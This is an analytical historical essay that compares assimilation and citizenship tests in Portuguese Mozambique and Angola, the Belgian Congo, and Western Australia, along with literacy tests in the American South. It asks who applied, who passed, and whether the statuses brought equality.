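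As the town grew and more Africans wore European clothes, this informal sorting let through more people than officials liked. In January 1917 the governor-general, Álvaro de Castro, issued an ordinance that made a certificate the only valid proof of assimilation. A black or mixed-race applicant had to speak, read and write Portuguese, practise monogamy, support a family through lawful income or work compatible with "European civilization", and have given up African customs entirely. The applicant wrote the request by hand and attached a statement from the local administrator, proof that he had passed a primary school examination, and either a civil marriage certificate or a written promise of monogamy. Inspectors then visited his home to check how clean it was and whether he ate European food at a table.

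A successful applicant's wife and children under eighteen gained the status with him. The ordinance exempted permanent civil servants and anyone with three years of secondary school. White settlers had to prove nothing, and Zamparoni points out that many would have failed. About a third could not read, others had no work, and some lived with several women and barely hid it.

The Portuguese government and officials in Mozambique soon disagreed about the rule. In November 1920 the government decreed that special laws could apply only to people who lived under African customs and wanted to keep doing so. Officials in Mozambique kept demanding certificates anyway, until the governor-general cancelled the requirement in August 1921. For the next six years the colony had no specific law on the matter.

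After a military coup in Portugal in 1926, the new regime issued a native statute for Angola and Mozambique that placed *indígenas* under a separate legal order. In 1927, Mozambique's government followed it with a milder definition of *indígena*. Applicants now only had to speak Portuguese, and the rule no longer mentioned monogamy or the complete abandonment of African customs. People needed a certificate only if officials doubted their status, but this happened more and more often, and hundreds of people petitioned to prove their status between 1932 and 1954. Two decrees of February 1929 renewed the native statute and set rules for private dealings between *indígenas* and everyone else.

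### The conditions of 1954

In the preamble to its statute of 20 May 1954 (Decree-Law 39,666), the Portuguese government acknowledged that only inconsistent local rules had governed the change from *indígena* to citizen. Under the statute, applicants in Angola, Mozambique or Guinea had to be over eighteen, speak Portuguese correctly, support themselves and their dependants from work or property, show the required conduct, education and habits, and have no record of evading military service or deserting.

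The local administrator could certify the applicant's Portuguese, income, conduct and habits, which were all the conditions that called for judgement. Good conduct also required no serious criminal sentence and no more than two minor prison terms. Applicants paid only the normal fee for an identity card. If the administrator refused to certify them, they could appeal to the governor, which suggests that ministers knew administrators might block people before they had applied.

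Some Africans could skip the examination. Public officials, registered traders, owners of industrial businesses and people who had completed the first stage of secondary school received the card if they proved their position. But *Memórias crioulas sobre as políticas de assimilação colonial em Angola (1926-1975)* (Nascimento, 2015) quotes João Vieira Lopes, later a leading Angolan nationalist, who recalled that in his youth pupils needed an identity card to enter secondary school and that only *assimilados* could get one. Children from *indígena* families would therefore have needed *assimilado* status to get the schooling that exempted them from the examination.

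The 1954 law was also harder on families than the 1917 ordinance. A new citizen's wife and children under eighteen could share his status only if they too spoke correct Portuguese and met the condition on conduct and habits. Nascimento adds that the children of existing *assimilados* no longer inherited the status and had to apply for it themselves at eighteen.

Anyone whose citizenship a judge revoked had thirty days to appeal. Comte (1962), in *Portuguese Africa and the Rule of Law*, a study for the International Commission of Jurists, objected that the statute gave no grounds for revocation. A white citizen's status was permanent. In an earlier case, in 1944, the authorities in Mozambique cancelled the certificate of Mott Monene Sicobele, aged 67, who had held it for twenty-five years. They said he had no property or occupation to support his family. Zamparoni suspects they really wanted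 to curb his work for an independent African church.

### Life without the certificate

The certificate mattered because the law treated *indígenas* as a supply of labour. In May 1911, the Provisional Government of the Portuguese Republic declared that all natives of the colonies had a "moral and legal" duty to work for their living and to improve their condition. They could choose how to fulfil this duty, but the authorities could compel anyone who did not. The head tax had a similar effect, because men without the money had to work instead.

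Officials also needed to know where these workers were. A 1928 labour code required every African man with native status to carry a work-book from the age of eighteen. It recorded his jobs, his home, his tax payments and how well he had worked. The 1954 statute required an *indígena* to get official permission before moving to another chiefdom. Witnesses told a United Nations committee that police in Angola arrested people found outside their home areas without a pass, and that officials had refused to let some people travel for medical treatment.

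Punishments differed too. A December 1954 decree replaced prison sentences for *indígenas* with compulsory labour lasting a third longer. Many witnesses said local officials also beat people with a leather whip or a perforated wooden paddle. Portuguese officials denied this, but Comte reports that a British minister gave the International Labour Organization's investigators a paddle he had obtained near the Angolan border in August 1961.

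A man with a certificate was exempt from forced labour and had access to the ordinary courts. He paid a property tax instead of the higher hut tax. During the First World War, African customers in Lourenço Marques even had to show a certificate to buy white bread.

Every certificate therefore deprived the state or an employer of a potential labourer. João Albasini, founder and editor of the Lourenço Marques newspaper *O Africano*, made a similar argument in 1911. Officials said that separate laws protected African customs, but Albasini replied that neither the hut tax nor forced labour was an African custom. He thought the laws were meant to keep Africans ignorant and settlers on top. This motive explains the separate legal regime better than the strictness of the test. A few thousand clerks and craftsmen made little difference to the labour supply of a colony with over five million people.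 They were more of a threat to white people who wanted the same jobs, and Zamparoni argues that the 1917 ordinance mainly targeted these clerks and craftsmen.

### How many could have qualified?

The statistical yearbooks classified people by colour and by whether they were "civilized", while Portuguese ministers insisted that the nation made no racial distinctions. Some published totals are misleading. Mata, in *Interracial Marriage in the Last Portuguese Colonial Empire*, gives about 93,000 "civilized" people in Mozambique in 1950, but most of them were white, Indian or of mixed ancestry. Comte's figures for black people, taken from the official yearbooks, are far lower.

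| Colony | Black people classed as "civilized" | Share of total population | Illiteracy in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea (1950) | 1,478 | 0.3% | 98.9% |
| Angola (1950) | 30,089 | 0.7% | 97% |
| Mozambique (1955) | 4,554 | 0.08% | 97.8% |

The last column is the best evidence that lack of schooling kept the numbers down. Whatever the examiners did, most Africans would have failed a test that required reading. But the state that set the test had also failed to provide the schools. In 1917 Albasini asked how it could demand written Portuguese when Mozambique had no official schools for Africans and no compulsory education. In Portugal itself, 40 percent of people over seven were illiterate in 1950, yet they were full citizens. The text of the 1954 statute required only spoken Portuguese, but Comte found that officials usually interpreted its education condition as requiring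 reading and writing as well.

Lack of schooling doesn't explain why so few educated Africans had the status. Comte cites figures that the writer Antonio de Figueiredo took from Mozambique's 1950 census. It recorded 164,580 Africans who spoke Portuguese correctly, of whom 56,270 could also read and write. Only 4,349 Africans were officially "civilized", or about one for every thirteen who were literate. Some of the others were presumably children or lacked the required income or habits. But even if half of the literate Africans could not have qualified, more than six would remain for each one with the status. Over the next five years, the "civilized" group grew by only 205.

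Angola had roughly the same illiteracy rate as Mozambique, but the share of its population classed as black and "civilized" was about nine times as large. Ninety-seven percent of Angola's people were illiterate, so only about 124,000 people of all races could read, at most four for each black person with the status. Schooling can hardly explain this difference. The cause may have been the local rules in force before 1954, the officials who applied them, or Luanda's old African families, who had lived as Portuguese citizens for generations.

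### Who applied, and who refused to

Application files, unlike a census, can show whether examiners were harsh, and those from the early years in Mozambique suggest they were not. Zamparoni found that only 242 people applied for a certificate between 1917 and 1922, about half of them black. He reports just three refusals. One man did not know Portuguese. Another, a former soldier and naval stoker, could not read, though he argued that he had enjoyed a citizen's privileges while in service. The third was a court officer whom the authorities considered white.

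Some examiners were easy to satisfy. Musi Chambeni, a businessman and property owner, seems to have traced his handwritten application over a carbon copy that someone else had prepared. The rules required the notary to vouch for both the handwriting and the signature. He vouched only for the signature, but Chambeni still got his certificate. Zamparoni thinks officials may have wanted a wealthy man as an example to others. Applicants who heard in advance about a home inspection borrowed European furniture from friends, so the inspections were a poor test of how they lived.

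About 80 percent of the certificates went to people paid by the state, including employees of Catholic missions, because the government had begun to require proof of assimilation from black and mixed-race staff who wanted to enter or stay in the civil service. Albasini's later newspaper, *O Brado Africano*, wrote in 1921 that most applicants had acted under threat of losing their livelihoods, and expressed pride that so few people had applied. Applications made under such pressure are poor evidence that Africans saw the status as a reward.

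Only five women applied in their own names, and twelve wives appeared on their husbands' certificates. Few women had formal jobs in the town, so few had an employer who demanded the document. Zamparoni suggests that some men also called themselves single to avoid a formal commitment to monogamy. But the number of female applicants understates how much the system concerned women. *Indígena or Não‐Indígena?*, which draws on case files from the whole period up to 1961, argues that women, marriage and interracial relationships were central to disputes over assimilation in the capital. It also finds that African men and women encouraged changes in the law, which fits the repeated changes to the rules for wives and children.

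Many of the people best able to pass objected to having to take the test. Within weeks of the 1917 ordinance, Albasini wrote that some Europeans in the colony behaved worse than the Africans they despised, and asked whether an educated black man was supposed to become "assimilated" to them. He also asked whether the administrators who judged applicants had completed three years of secondary school themselves. In a formal protest in 1919, he and other members of the Grémio Africano, an association of educated Africans, complained of having to show their certificates to white bakers who could not read them. Albasini then took the campaign to Lisbon, where he wrote for a socialist newspaper. Zamparoni credits this pressure for the more liberal decree of 1920.

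These men accepted the European way of life that the test rewarded, but objected to having to prove that they followed it when white people did not have to. But the boycott was far from complete. Members of the Grémio received 25 of the 95 certificates issued in the first two years. In 1916, 51 people asked the government to recognize the association. Officials refused the following year because only seven of the 51 had certificates and the law allowed only citizens to form an association. People who joined the boycott also risked arrest and forced labour, and those in state jobs lost protection against inflation.

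Luanda's Creole families had more to lose. They were mostly of mixed African and European descent, and some traced their ancestry to seventeenth-century Dutch traders. They had been legally "civilized" until the 1926 statute replaced that status with *assimilado*, which they regarded as a demotion. Nascimento shows that they disagreed about how to respond. The Pinto de Andrade family accepted the new status. Amélia Mingas, from another family, later stressed that she had always carried a Portuguese citizen's identity card, not an *assimilado*'s. The card did not protect her from racism, and she recalled that white people called her a monkey when she left her neighbourhood.

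The benefits of becoming an *assimilado* were also shrinking. From 1921 the colonial government put *assimilados* in a separate African branch of Angola's civil service. Rules from 1929 barred them from rising above first clerk and set lower pay for non-Europeans in public and private jobs. An educated man could reasonably decide that the certificate was not worth the humiliation of applying.

### What would separate the explanations

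Portuguese officials said that Africans did not apply because they were content with customary law and exemption from certain taxes and saw little point in citizenship. This may have been true of many villagers. The 1954 statute guaranteed shared village land to *indígenas* living in traditional communities, so a farmer might have worried that citizenship would end his claim to it. But people could dislike the test without being content with native status. The historian James Duffy, whom Comte cites, thought that Africans left Angola and Mozambique in large numbers mainly to escape the work-book system.

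Figueiredo blamed the administrators instead. Mozambique had 48,213 white residents in 1950, fewer than its literate Africans, so an open route to citizenship could eventually have made Africans the majority of voters. Comte found this explanation more plausible than the official account and concluded that administrators had done nothing to encourage applications and little to approve them. The motive is credible, but neither writer gives figures for refusals. The count of three refusals from 1917 to 1922 does not settle the question, because it comes from a much earlier period and leaves out anyone who gave up after failing to get the administrator's statement.

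On this evidence, lack of schooling explains why *assimilados* had to be a small minority, but not why there were so few in Mozambique. In the first years after 1917, reluctance to apply probably mattered more than formal refusals. For 1950, nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed, partly because strict examiners also discourage people from applying. If a man doesn't apply because he expects the administrator to insult him, both his reluctance and the administrator's conduct keep him out.

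Better evidence would follow what people did after passing the primary school examination. If most of them applied and failed, the examiners were the obstacle. If they seldom applied, a historian would need to know whether they had first asked for the administrator's statement, and what they said about the test in letters and petitions. Comparing districts with similar schools but different administrators would help isolate the examiner's effect. A sharp rise in successful claims around 1927, after Mozambique dropped its reading requirement, would suggest that literacy had been the main barrier. *Between colonial control and African agency* (Pereira 2019) examines applications of this kind in Mozambique's historical archive. ICS-ULisboa, a social science institute in Lisbon, describes them as documents that Africans wrote themselves.

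### Repeal without readiness

In an interview published in May 1961, Portugal's prime minister, António de Oliveira Salazar, said that a law recognizing citizenship took minutes to draft but a real citizen "takes centuries to achieve". His government repealed the native statute with a one-sentence decree on 6 September. Angola had been in revolt since March, and the United Nations and the International Labour Organization were investigating Portuguese rule in Africa.

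The government's lawyer told the labour investigators that the average African had developed so far that no distinction remained between civilized and uncivilized. Comte, writing the following year, still put illiteracy at 97 percent or more in all three colonies. Schooling had not changed enough to make millions of people ready at once, so either they had not needed the examination before or the government was willing to drop its standard under political pressure.

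The repeal did not give most Africans a vote. Under the existing electoral law, a man had to read and write Portuguese or pay at least a hundred escudos in certain taxes, and the special tax on Africans did not count. A woman needed some secondary or technical education. These rules also applied to white people, so they were an ordinary, if restrictive, voting qualification. The labour code of 1928 was still in force when Comte finished his study in June 1962, and its work-book applied only to Africans.

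## Did passing bring equality? Merit cards in the Belgian Congo and citizenship certificates in Western Australia

Historians know more about who obtained a certificate in Mozambique than about how it affected their lives afterwards. The evidence on what holders gained is better for the Belgian Congo, because committee minutes, applicants' letters and a monthly magazine written by educated Congolese have survived. *The Lumumba Generation* (Tödt 2021) draws on all three.

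Belgian colonial law treated Africans and Europeans as separate categories, with different courts and punishments. Towards the end of the Second World War, *évolués* began to press publicly for release from the African category. The colony's government council rejected a plan for a special card in 1947. Pierre Wigny, the colonial minister, bypassed the council by having the governor-general create the civic merit card by emergency decree in July 1948. He saw the card as a stopgap and asked a commission under the jurist Antoine Sohier to consider full legal equality for some Congolese.

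France had already gone much further. In 1946 it abolished forced labour and the special penal rules for Africans in its colonies, and made the inhabitants citizens whatever civil law they lived under. The capital of French Equatorial Africa faced Léopoldville, the Belgian colony's capital, across the Congo River, so *évolués* in Léopoldville knew that Africans on the other side had these rights without any examination.

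### The card and the home visit

An applicant for the card had to be at least twenty-one, live monogamously and have had a clean criminal record for five years. People who could not read needed references from employers. Women needed proof that they had attended a *foyer social*, a centre where Belgian women taught housekeeping. Officials could check all this fairly easily. But applicants also had to demonstrate "good behaviour and habits" that showed a sincere desire for a higher level of civilization, and the decree gave no way to measure this.

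Missionaries and officials had already published advice on the subject. In 1945 the Jesuit missionary Jean Coméliau published *L'Évolué*, a short manners guide that let readers score themselves out of 100. Education and salary were worth up to 25 points each and morality up to 50, with Christian faith its most important part. According to the guide, a reader who scored under 60 had only begun to develop, and one who scored under 50 still had everything to learn. Coméliau thought a man needed 80 points to deserve special legal treatment. The committees did not use his scale, but they gave private morality similar weight.

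The applicant wrote to the local territorial official, who had three months to investigate. The official collected school reports and a police record, and asked employers, former teachers and existing cardholders about the applicant's work and private life. A district committee then decided by majority vote, usually without meeting the candidate. The 1948 decree gave two of a committee's four seats to Congolese cardholders, but Europeans could still dominate. At a 1953 meeting in the district of Lac Léopold II, only two of the nine members present were Congolese.

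The first Congolese committee members received their cards without an examination, because the committees could not start work until they included some cardholders. Antoine-Marie Mobé, a government clerk, asked in print why everyone else could not have the same favour.

Officials often visited applicants' homes without warning. Tödt (2025), in *Colonial Masters of Ceremony*, describes how they asked neighbours about possible affairs and looked into every corner of the house. An applicant could fail because he had too little furniture, or because his family did not eat together at a table or ate with their hands. The committee in Kivu, a district with many European planters, used a questionnaire to ask what music the applicant listened to, whether his children had been born in hospital, and whether he had debts or practised magic.

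The surviving reports describe candidates' homes in detail. One official found the living room of Antoine P., a doctor's assistant, very respectable, but complained of untidy bedrooms, a smell in the kitchen and pots that did not look regularly washed. He also noted that Antoine P.'s wife was not taking a housekeeping course. Another candidate, Benoît C., had a spotless house with a radio, a gramophone and curtains at every window, but the committee turned him down because he had fathered a child with a woman other than his wife.

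Good conduct at home was not enough either. Jacques K., a 27-year-old clerk, had a Christian marriage, a good education and a clean record when he applied in September 1952. The territorial official reported that he kept away from uneducated Congolese and looked down on them. A Belgian doctor on the committee replied that the man was new to the area, and the public prosecutor did not consider this a reason to refuse him. Ten months after applying, Jacques K. learned that his private and professional conduct was impeccable but that he was "not yet a member of the elite", and that he could try again in two years. His distance from uneducated Congolese was an odd reason to withhold a card that would have separated him from them in law.

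Politics also affected how strict the committees were. Officials in Brussels wanted the first holders to be people whom hostile settlers could not criticize. In 1950 the governor of Katanga, the province with the most powerful settler lobby, asked for 150 more cards. The governor-general, who wanted selection to be strictest where settlers objected most, refused. A candidate's chances therefore depended partly on how his European neighbours felt about the policy.

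### Registration under European law

Sohier's commission proposed equality in every area of law for a small group of fully "assimilated" Congolese, mainly priests and future university graduates. Settlers campaigned against the plan in the press and lobbied the ministry. In March 1952 the Conseil Colonial, which advised the minister in Brussels, recommended a weaker version. According to its minutes, colonialism had never aimed to turn Africans into Europeans. In May the minister introduced the weaker version as the reformed *immatriculation*.

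A court decided these applications. The public prosecutor announced the applicant's name and gave anyone two months to object, while the territorial official investigated the family. The husband and wife then answered questions before a judge and four assessors. Patrice Lumumba, then a post office clerk in Stanleyville, later described the hearing. The court asked about the legal effects of *immatriculation*, but also whether the wife took refuge with her aunts after a quarrel and how she spent her husband's wages.

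| | Civic merit card | *Immatriculation* |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained the status | The applicant | The applicant, his wife and children |
| Criminal law | The same courts and prison conditions as Europeans, from 1952 | The same courts and prison conditions as Europeans |
| Civil law | Access to a European judge in disputes | Equality with Europeans |
| Movement | Exemption from the night curfew in African districts | Free movement in European districts too, from 1954 |
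| Equal pay | No | No |
| Withdrawal for misconduct | Possible | Not possible |

The card also spared its holders from flogging, but that advantage ended in less than three years, when the government banned flogging for everyone. Holders of either status could drink wine and spirits in three of the provinces and watch films that the censors had not cleared for Africans. Equal treatment in the criminal courts helped only people accused of crimes, and applicants had needed a clean record to qualify. Holders also lost the reduced court fees that other Congolese paid.

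Many *évolués* cared more about pay. Congolese and Europeans worked under different kinds of contract, and even the lowest European salary band paid more than the best Congolese contract. Sohier reportedly gave up on equal pay because he feared that employers who had to pay everyone the same would hire Europeans. Neither status brought a vote, but Belgians living in the Congo could not vote either.

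Businesses and officials often ignored the rights that cardholders had. Tödt cites an official inquiry in Elisabethville, the capital of Katanga, which found that only three of eighteen owners of hotels, restaurants and cafés admitted members of the Congolese elite in 1956. The others would rather face complaints of discrimination than lose European customers. During an identity check, one colonial official called a man's card worthless and threw it at his feet. Léon Pétillon, who became governor-general in 1952, cited the incident in a circular and threatened to punish staff who behaved this way. The government had meant the card partly as a reward to encourage others, and employees who treated holders with contempt were undermining that policy.

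### How many people passed

By January 1959 the authorities had issued 1,557 cards and granted 217 *immatriculations*. Tödt puts the total at 2,325 people, including wives and children. That is less than 0.02 percent of a population of about 13 million, but, as in Portuguese Africa, most people had too little schooling to have a realistic chance of qualifying.

A comparison with the roughly 100,000 *évolués* is more useful. That estimate covers educated workers and the self-employed but not their families, so the comparable figure excludes the wives and children among the 2,325 people. This leaves 1,774 awards, or about 1.8 percent of the *évolués*, compared with 2.3 percent if wives and children are included. The 1.8 percent is slightly too high because some people received both kinds of award and are counted twice.

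Most *évolués* never applied, so even 1.8 percent is not a pass rate. Tödt finds that committees approved about one card application in three. For *immatriculation*, the official reports for 1953 to 1956 and 1958 show 176 successes out of 378 applications, or 47 percent. From these rates, Tödt estimates that fewer than 5,000 people ever applied for the card and fewer than 500 for *immatriculation*. If so, about nineteen out of twenty *évolués* never applied for the card.

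Strict examiners and reluctant candidates therefore both kept the numbers down, and historians can put rough figures on each here, unlike in Mozambique. One in three applicants passed, which was a low rate considering that most came from the better-educated and better-paid part of the population. Many of those who did not apply probably thought the benefits were too small. When the Kivu committee asked for opinions, one answer was that it was "not worth acquiring the card".

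Some of the people the planners most wanted to reach also did not apply. The government told Congolese priests that applying for the card would humiliate them, since their education already placed them above it, and later advised them not to seek *immatriculation*. Many priests preferred to remain under the same law as their parishioners.

### What holders made of it

Patrice S., a medical assistant who had served as a field nurse in Burma during the war, was the first person in the Congo to have his card withdrawn. The committee in Lac Léopold II approved him in December 1949. On New Year's Eve, perhaps while celebrating, he broke the night curfew and was fined for that and for being mildly drunk. An anonymous letter then accused him of having two lovers, and the head of the local mission supported the claim. In September 1950, before any public ceremony, the district commissioner ordered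 his card withdrawn for a year. The committee's chairman wanted to make the withdrawal permanent, but most members voted against him. Further inquiries cleared Patrice S., and he got the card back in July 1952.

The curfew applied only to Congolese, so a European could have walked home at the same hour, in the same condition, without committing that offence. Cardholders became exempt only about eighteen months after his fine. Press reports of his award ceremony praised him as a model father and did not mention the withdrawal.

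Antoine-Roger Bolamba edited *Voix du Congolais*, a magazine that the colonial government published for *évolués*. He had campaigned for the card and welcomed it warmly in 1948. He also wanted committees to be strict, examining how applicants lived and separating the "genuine from the false" *évolués*. Tödt argues that such writers helped create the standard that later kept their own readers out. Bolamba received his card at a ceremony in Léopoldville in 1950. By July 1951 he was asking in print, "What good is the document to us?" and complaining that Europeans humiliated cardholders. Since the government controlled the magazine, he may well have been angrier than he showed in his articles. But he did not break with the authorities, and in late 1956 he became the first Congolese member of a colonial minister's cabinet.

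Lumumba applied for *immatriculation* in August 1952, within three months of the reform. The court refused him, but he appealed with the support of a Belgian lawyer and won in August 1954, at a cost of 1,180 francs, about half a month's pay for a government clerk. During those two years he led several associations, published 34 newspaper and magazine articles and gave a speech praising the explorer Henry Morton Stanley for bringing the Congolese peace and human dignity. He may have meant some of it, but he also had good reason to sound loyal while under investigation. In October 1955 he complained in *Voix du Congolais* that Congolese still had only limited access to places in Stanleyville that Europeans used. As prime minister, he said at the independence ceremony in June 1960 that the law "was never the same, depending on whether one was white or black".

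Antoine Omari, a bookkeeper in Léopoldville, changed his mind in a similar way. He applied for the card in January 1949, heard nothing for eleven months and received it in July 1952, when he gave a speech honouring King Leopold II. In 1957 he wrote that holders were a "sacrificed generation". They had the same duties as Europeans but not the same pay, and other Congolese mocked them for abandoning African customs in pursuit of an equality they would never fully enjoy.

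In 1953 a group of holders protested by handing back their *immatriculation* papers to the prosecutor in Léopoldville. Tödt argues that half-hearted reforms produced the embittered elite that the Belgians had always feared. Joseph Kasa-Vubu, the independent country's first president, had received both the card and *immatriculation*, so two of the most important leaders of 1960 had been through the system.

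But disappointment with these schemes cannot explain independence by itself. The schemes involved fewer than 1,800 awards, and other changes were under way. From 1954 a dispute between Belgian Catholics and Liberals over control of schools gave educated Congolese political allies. In 1956 a Belgian academic published a thirty-year timetable for emancipation, and in 1957 the first town elections made *évolués* seek support from the people the card had set them apart from. Frustration helps explain why men who had praised the Belgians came to lead the movement against them, but it explains less well why independence came as early as 1960.

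### Western Australia's citizenship certificate

Western Australia's *Natives (Citizenship Rights) Act, 1944* promised far more than either Belgian scheme. In law, an Aboriginal adult who obtained a certificate of citizenship was "no longer a native or aborigine" and had all the rights and duties of any other British subject. Aboriginal people without a certificate remained under state laws that controlled where they lived, where they worked and their contact with family.

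Prince, in *Habits of Civilised Life*, argues that the state was offering Aboriginal people something they already had. They were British subjects, and a federal law of 1948 made them Australian citizens. He also considers the state's Act unlawful, because citizenship was a federal matter. In practice, the certificate released its holder from the state's own restrictions. George Howard, a Noongar man from the state's south-west, told a Rotary lunch in Perth in 1954 that he would have to pay fees and submit to an investigation, only to learn that he was "a natural-born Australian".

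Under the original 1944 text, an applicant went before a magistrate with two written references and a sworn declaration that for two years he had "dissolved tribal and native association", except with his closest relatives. Find & Connect's *Native (Citizenship Rights) Act 1944, Western Australia* explains that this exception let him keep in touch with his children, parents and siblings. It did not cover aunts, cousins or friends. He also had to have an honourable discharge from the armed forces or otherwise be a "fit and proper person".

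The magistrate then had to satisfy himself that the applicant had lived in a "civilised" manner for two years, spoke and understood English, worked hard, behaved well and could manage his own affairs. The applicant had to be free of active leprosy, syphilis, yaws and granuloma, and the magistrate had to believe that full rights would benefit the applicant. The Commissioner of Native Affairs could send a lawyer to oppose the application. The applicant could have a lawyer too but, unlike Lumumba, he could not appeal.

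The Australian law required applicants to stop mixing with most other Aboriginal people. This was almost the reverse of the condition Jacques K. failed in the Congo, where the committee wanted him to mix more with uneducated Africans. In both places, officials treated people's friendships as evidence in deciding their legal status, while white residents did not have to account for theirs.

Hearings resembled criminal trials, with local police as witnesses, and Prince adds that applicants endured medical examinations and home inspections. In 1955 Jack Shandley, the head stockman on a cattle station, travelled 300 kilometres to the court at Derby, and the authorities refused him without giving a reason. Even after serving with the Australian troops who held the Libyan port of Tobruk in the Second World War, James Brennan could not drink in a pub at home without a certificate. His certificate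 dates from November 1950, according to the list of illustrations in *Subjects and Aliens* (Bagnall and Prince, 2023).

Total figures for the certificates are hard to find, but a police report from 1947 mentions the holder of certificate number 152. If officials numbered them in a single series, magistrates had issued at least 152 in under three years. Holders called the document a "dog tag" or "dog collar". The state did not repeal the Act until 1971.

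### Losing the status

Anyone could ask a magistrate to suspend or cancel a certificate. The 1944 Act let the magistrate do so if the holder no longer lived in a "civilised" manner, had two convictions under the state's native administration law or for habitual drunkenness, or had caught one of the listed diseases. Once his certificate was suspended or cancelled, the holder became a "native" in law again. If the suspension was indefinite, he could get the certificate back by proving to a magistrate that his conduct and character justified it.

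A constable saw Sport Charles Jones, the holder of certificate 152, carrying two bottles of beer across a Perth street, and a court fined him for supplying beer to a "native". The conviction could have counted towards cancelling his certificate if the offence came under the native administration law. White people who supplied drink also risked a fine, but not the loss of their citizenship.

An Aboriginal certificate holder with repeated convictions for drunkenness, or with leprosy, could become a "native" again, while a white Western Australian in the same position remained a citizen. This differs from prison sentences and driving bans, which also take away rights for bad conduct but apply to the whole population. Even when a certificate holder had the same rights as a white citizen, only the certificate holder's were conditional in this way. The Belgian card worked in much the same way,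 as did Portuguese citizenship for former *indígenas*.

In the Congo, committees had withdrawn only 42 of the 1,557 cards by the end of 1958, or just under 3 percent. But even holders who kept their cards had to worry about what a jealous neighbour might write to the authorities. Patrice S. went without his card for almost two years because of accusations that officials later rejected.

Revocation might still be useful if it made examiners more willing to approve doubtful candidates, but there is little sign of this in the Congo. Committees approved about a third of applications for the merit card, which they could revoke, while courts approved nearly half of applications for *immatriculation*, which they could not withdraw for misconduct. The comparison is rough because the candidates for *immatriculation* were probably stronger.

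People who can lose their status for doing what others are allowed to do are therefore not equal to them, even if the status brings benefits. Equal citizens need the same rights and the same protection against losing them. *Immatriculation* came closer to this in civil law, because a family that had obtained it did not have to keep proving itself. But its holders still earned less than Europeans, and most hotel owners in Elisabethville turned them away.

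## Did the tests measure what they claimed to? Literacy tests in the American South

The committees in the Congo did not inspect Europeans' homes, so we can't know how many Europeans would have passed. The literacy tests of the American South left better evidence because they formally applied to everyone, and some registrars kept the written answers of both Black and white applicants, so we can compare how officials graded them.

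### Mississippi's plan

Before 1890, an adult male citizen could register to vote in Mississippi once he had lived in the state for six months and in his county for one month, unless insanity or certain criminal convictions disqualified him. The convention of 1890 added the reading test and its understanding clause, but it also added other requirements. A voter now had to have lived in the state for two years and in his district for one. He had to have paid all his taxes, including a poll tax of two dollars a year, by February of the year in which he wanted to vote, and show proof. Every existing voter also had to register again before the first election after January 1, 1892. The delegates brought the constitution into force without a popular vote.

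Under the understanding clause, a man who could not read could still qualify to vote, but only if the registrar accepted his answer. According to the federal government, every registrar in the state from at least 1892 was white.

The delegates were open about their purpose. The United States' *Answers to Interrogatories of State of Mississippi*, filed in a 1960s lawsuit, collects their statements. It is one side's case, but many of the quotations come from the convention's journal or from a Jackson newspaper that delegates used as their unofficial record. Senator J. Z. George, who later got the credit for the clause, said in 1889 that the convention's first duty would be to keep the state under white control by means the federal constitution allowed. The franchise committee resolved to secure permanent "intelligent rule". The handwritten minutes show the word "white" crossed out before that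 phrase.

Another committee wanted Congress to repeal the Fifteenth Amendment. Its resolution described Black people as unequal to the responsibility of government "even if its people were educated". To anyone who believed that, a Black man who passed a literacy test was as unfit as one who failed, so the test was useless as a measure of fitness. A third motive was embarrassment. One delegate, Judge Chrisman, admitted that white men had held power since 1875 by stuffing ballot boxes, committing perjury and using violence, which a legal method of exclusion would let them stop.

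In 1946 Mississippi's Senator Theodore Bilbo was still boasting about the clause. According to an article in Southern Exposure, he said that George had written a constitution that very few white men and no Black men could explain. If Bilbo was right about the white men, an honest registrar would have had to reject nearly all of them.

*United States v. State of Mississippi* (Cameron, 1964) gives the government's figures for voter registration in the state. By 1899, about 82 percent of white men of voting age were registered, compared with 9 percent of Black men. In 1954, the figures for adults were 63 and 5 percent. Many more Black Mississippians could read by then than in 1890, so their registration rate should have risen if the test had measured literacy. The government also alleged that registrars had made literate Black applicants interpret the constitution, although the 1890 text allowed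 a man to qualify by reading alone. The judges had not yet tried these claims and took them as true only to decide whether the lawsuit could go ahead.

### How white voters avoided the test

*United States of America v. State of Louisiana* (Wisdom, 1963), a federal court ruling, describes how Louisiana's convention of 1898 considered and rejected Mississippi's understanding clause, partly because some delegates thought it would invite fraud. The delegates instead required a voter either to show that he could read and write or to own property worth at least $300. To prove his literacy, an applicant had to complete the registration form without help, and the form asked for his age in years, months and days. By one estimate, no more than a tenth of Black men of voting age could have done this.

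About 40 percent of Louisiana's registered voters were illiterate, so the delegates needed a way to spare the white ones. They exempted any man who had been entitled to vote on or before January 1, 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. This was a grandfather clause like North Carolina's. Louisiana had limited the vote to white men until after that date, so the clause did not need to mention race. By the time it expired in September 1898, it had let 37,877 white men and 111 Black men register.

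The legislature also ordered a new registration of all voters. On January 1, 1897, the rolls had listed 130,344 Black voters and 164,088 white voters. By March 17, 1900, they listed 5,320 Black voters, a fall of 96 percent, and 125,437 white voters, a fall of 24 percent. The white losses show that even a carefully designed exemption left out many white voters. By 1910, only 730 Black men were still on the rolls.

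In 1864, when Black men could not vote in Louisiana, a convention there allowed the legislature to extend the vote to men who qualified through military service, taxes or "intellectual fitness". Opponents attacked the proposal as Black suffrage, and at least one delegate walked out. While the law excluded every Black man, a test could let some of them vote. After the Fifteenth Amendment outlawed that exclusion, Southern lawmakers used tests to restore most of it.

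The US Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in 1915, and Louisiana held a new convention in 1921 to replace its own. The suffrage committee met in secret and kept no minutes. Its chairman, a former governor, had proposed limiting the vote to people who had lived north of the twentieth parallel before Columbus reached America, by which he must have meant their descendants. The committee rejected this and adopted the understanding clause that the convention of 1898 had found too dishonest. A large delegation of Black leaders asked the committee for the vote and for better schools. Several of them were willing to accept an educational requirement if it was objective.

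### An application form from the 1950s

Mississippi made its test harder in 1954. Applicants had been able to qualify by either reading or understanding a section of the state constitution. Now they had to read and write a section, interpret it, and explain the duties of citizenship. Voters had rejected a similar amendment in 1952. Then the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, and white Mississippians formed Citizens' Councils to defend segregation. The councils made the amendment their first statewide campaign. About 95 percent of registered voters were white, and because registration was permanent, people already registered would not have to take the new test.

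The standard application form required applicants to name their employer and place of business before they reached the test. Black applicants knew that the registrar would pass this information to the local Citizens' Council, which would press the employer to dismiss them. If they owned a shop or farm, the council could organize a boycott by white customers, suppliers and lenders. The form also asked for a home address, which could help anyone planning violence. Some qualified people therefore had good reason not to apply, even if they expected to pass.

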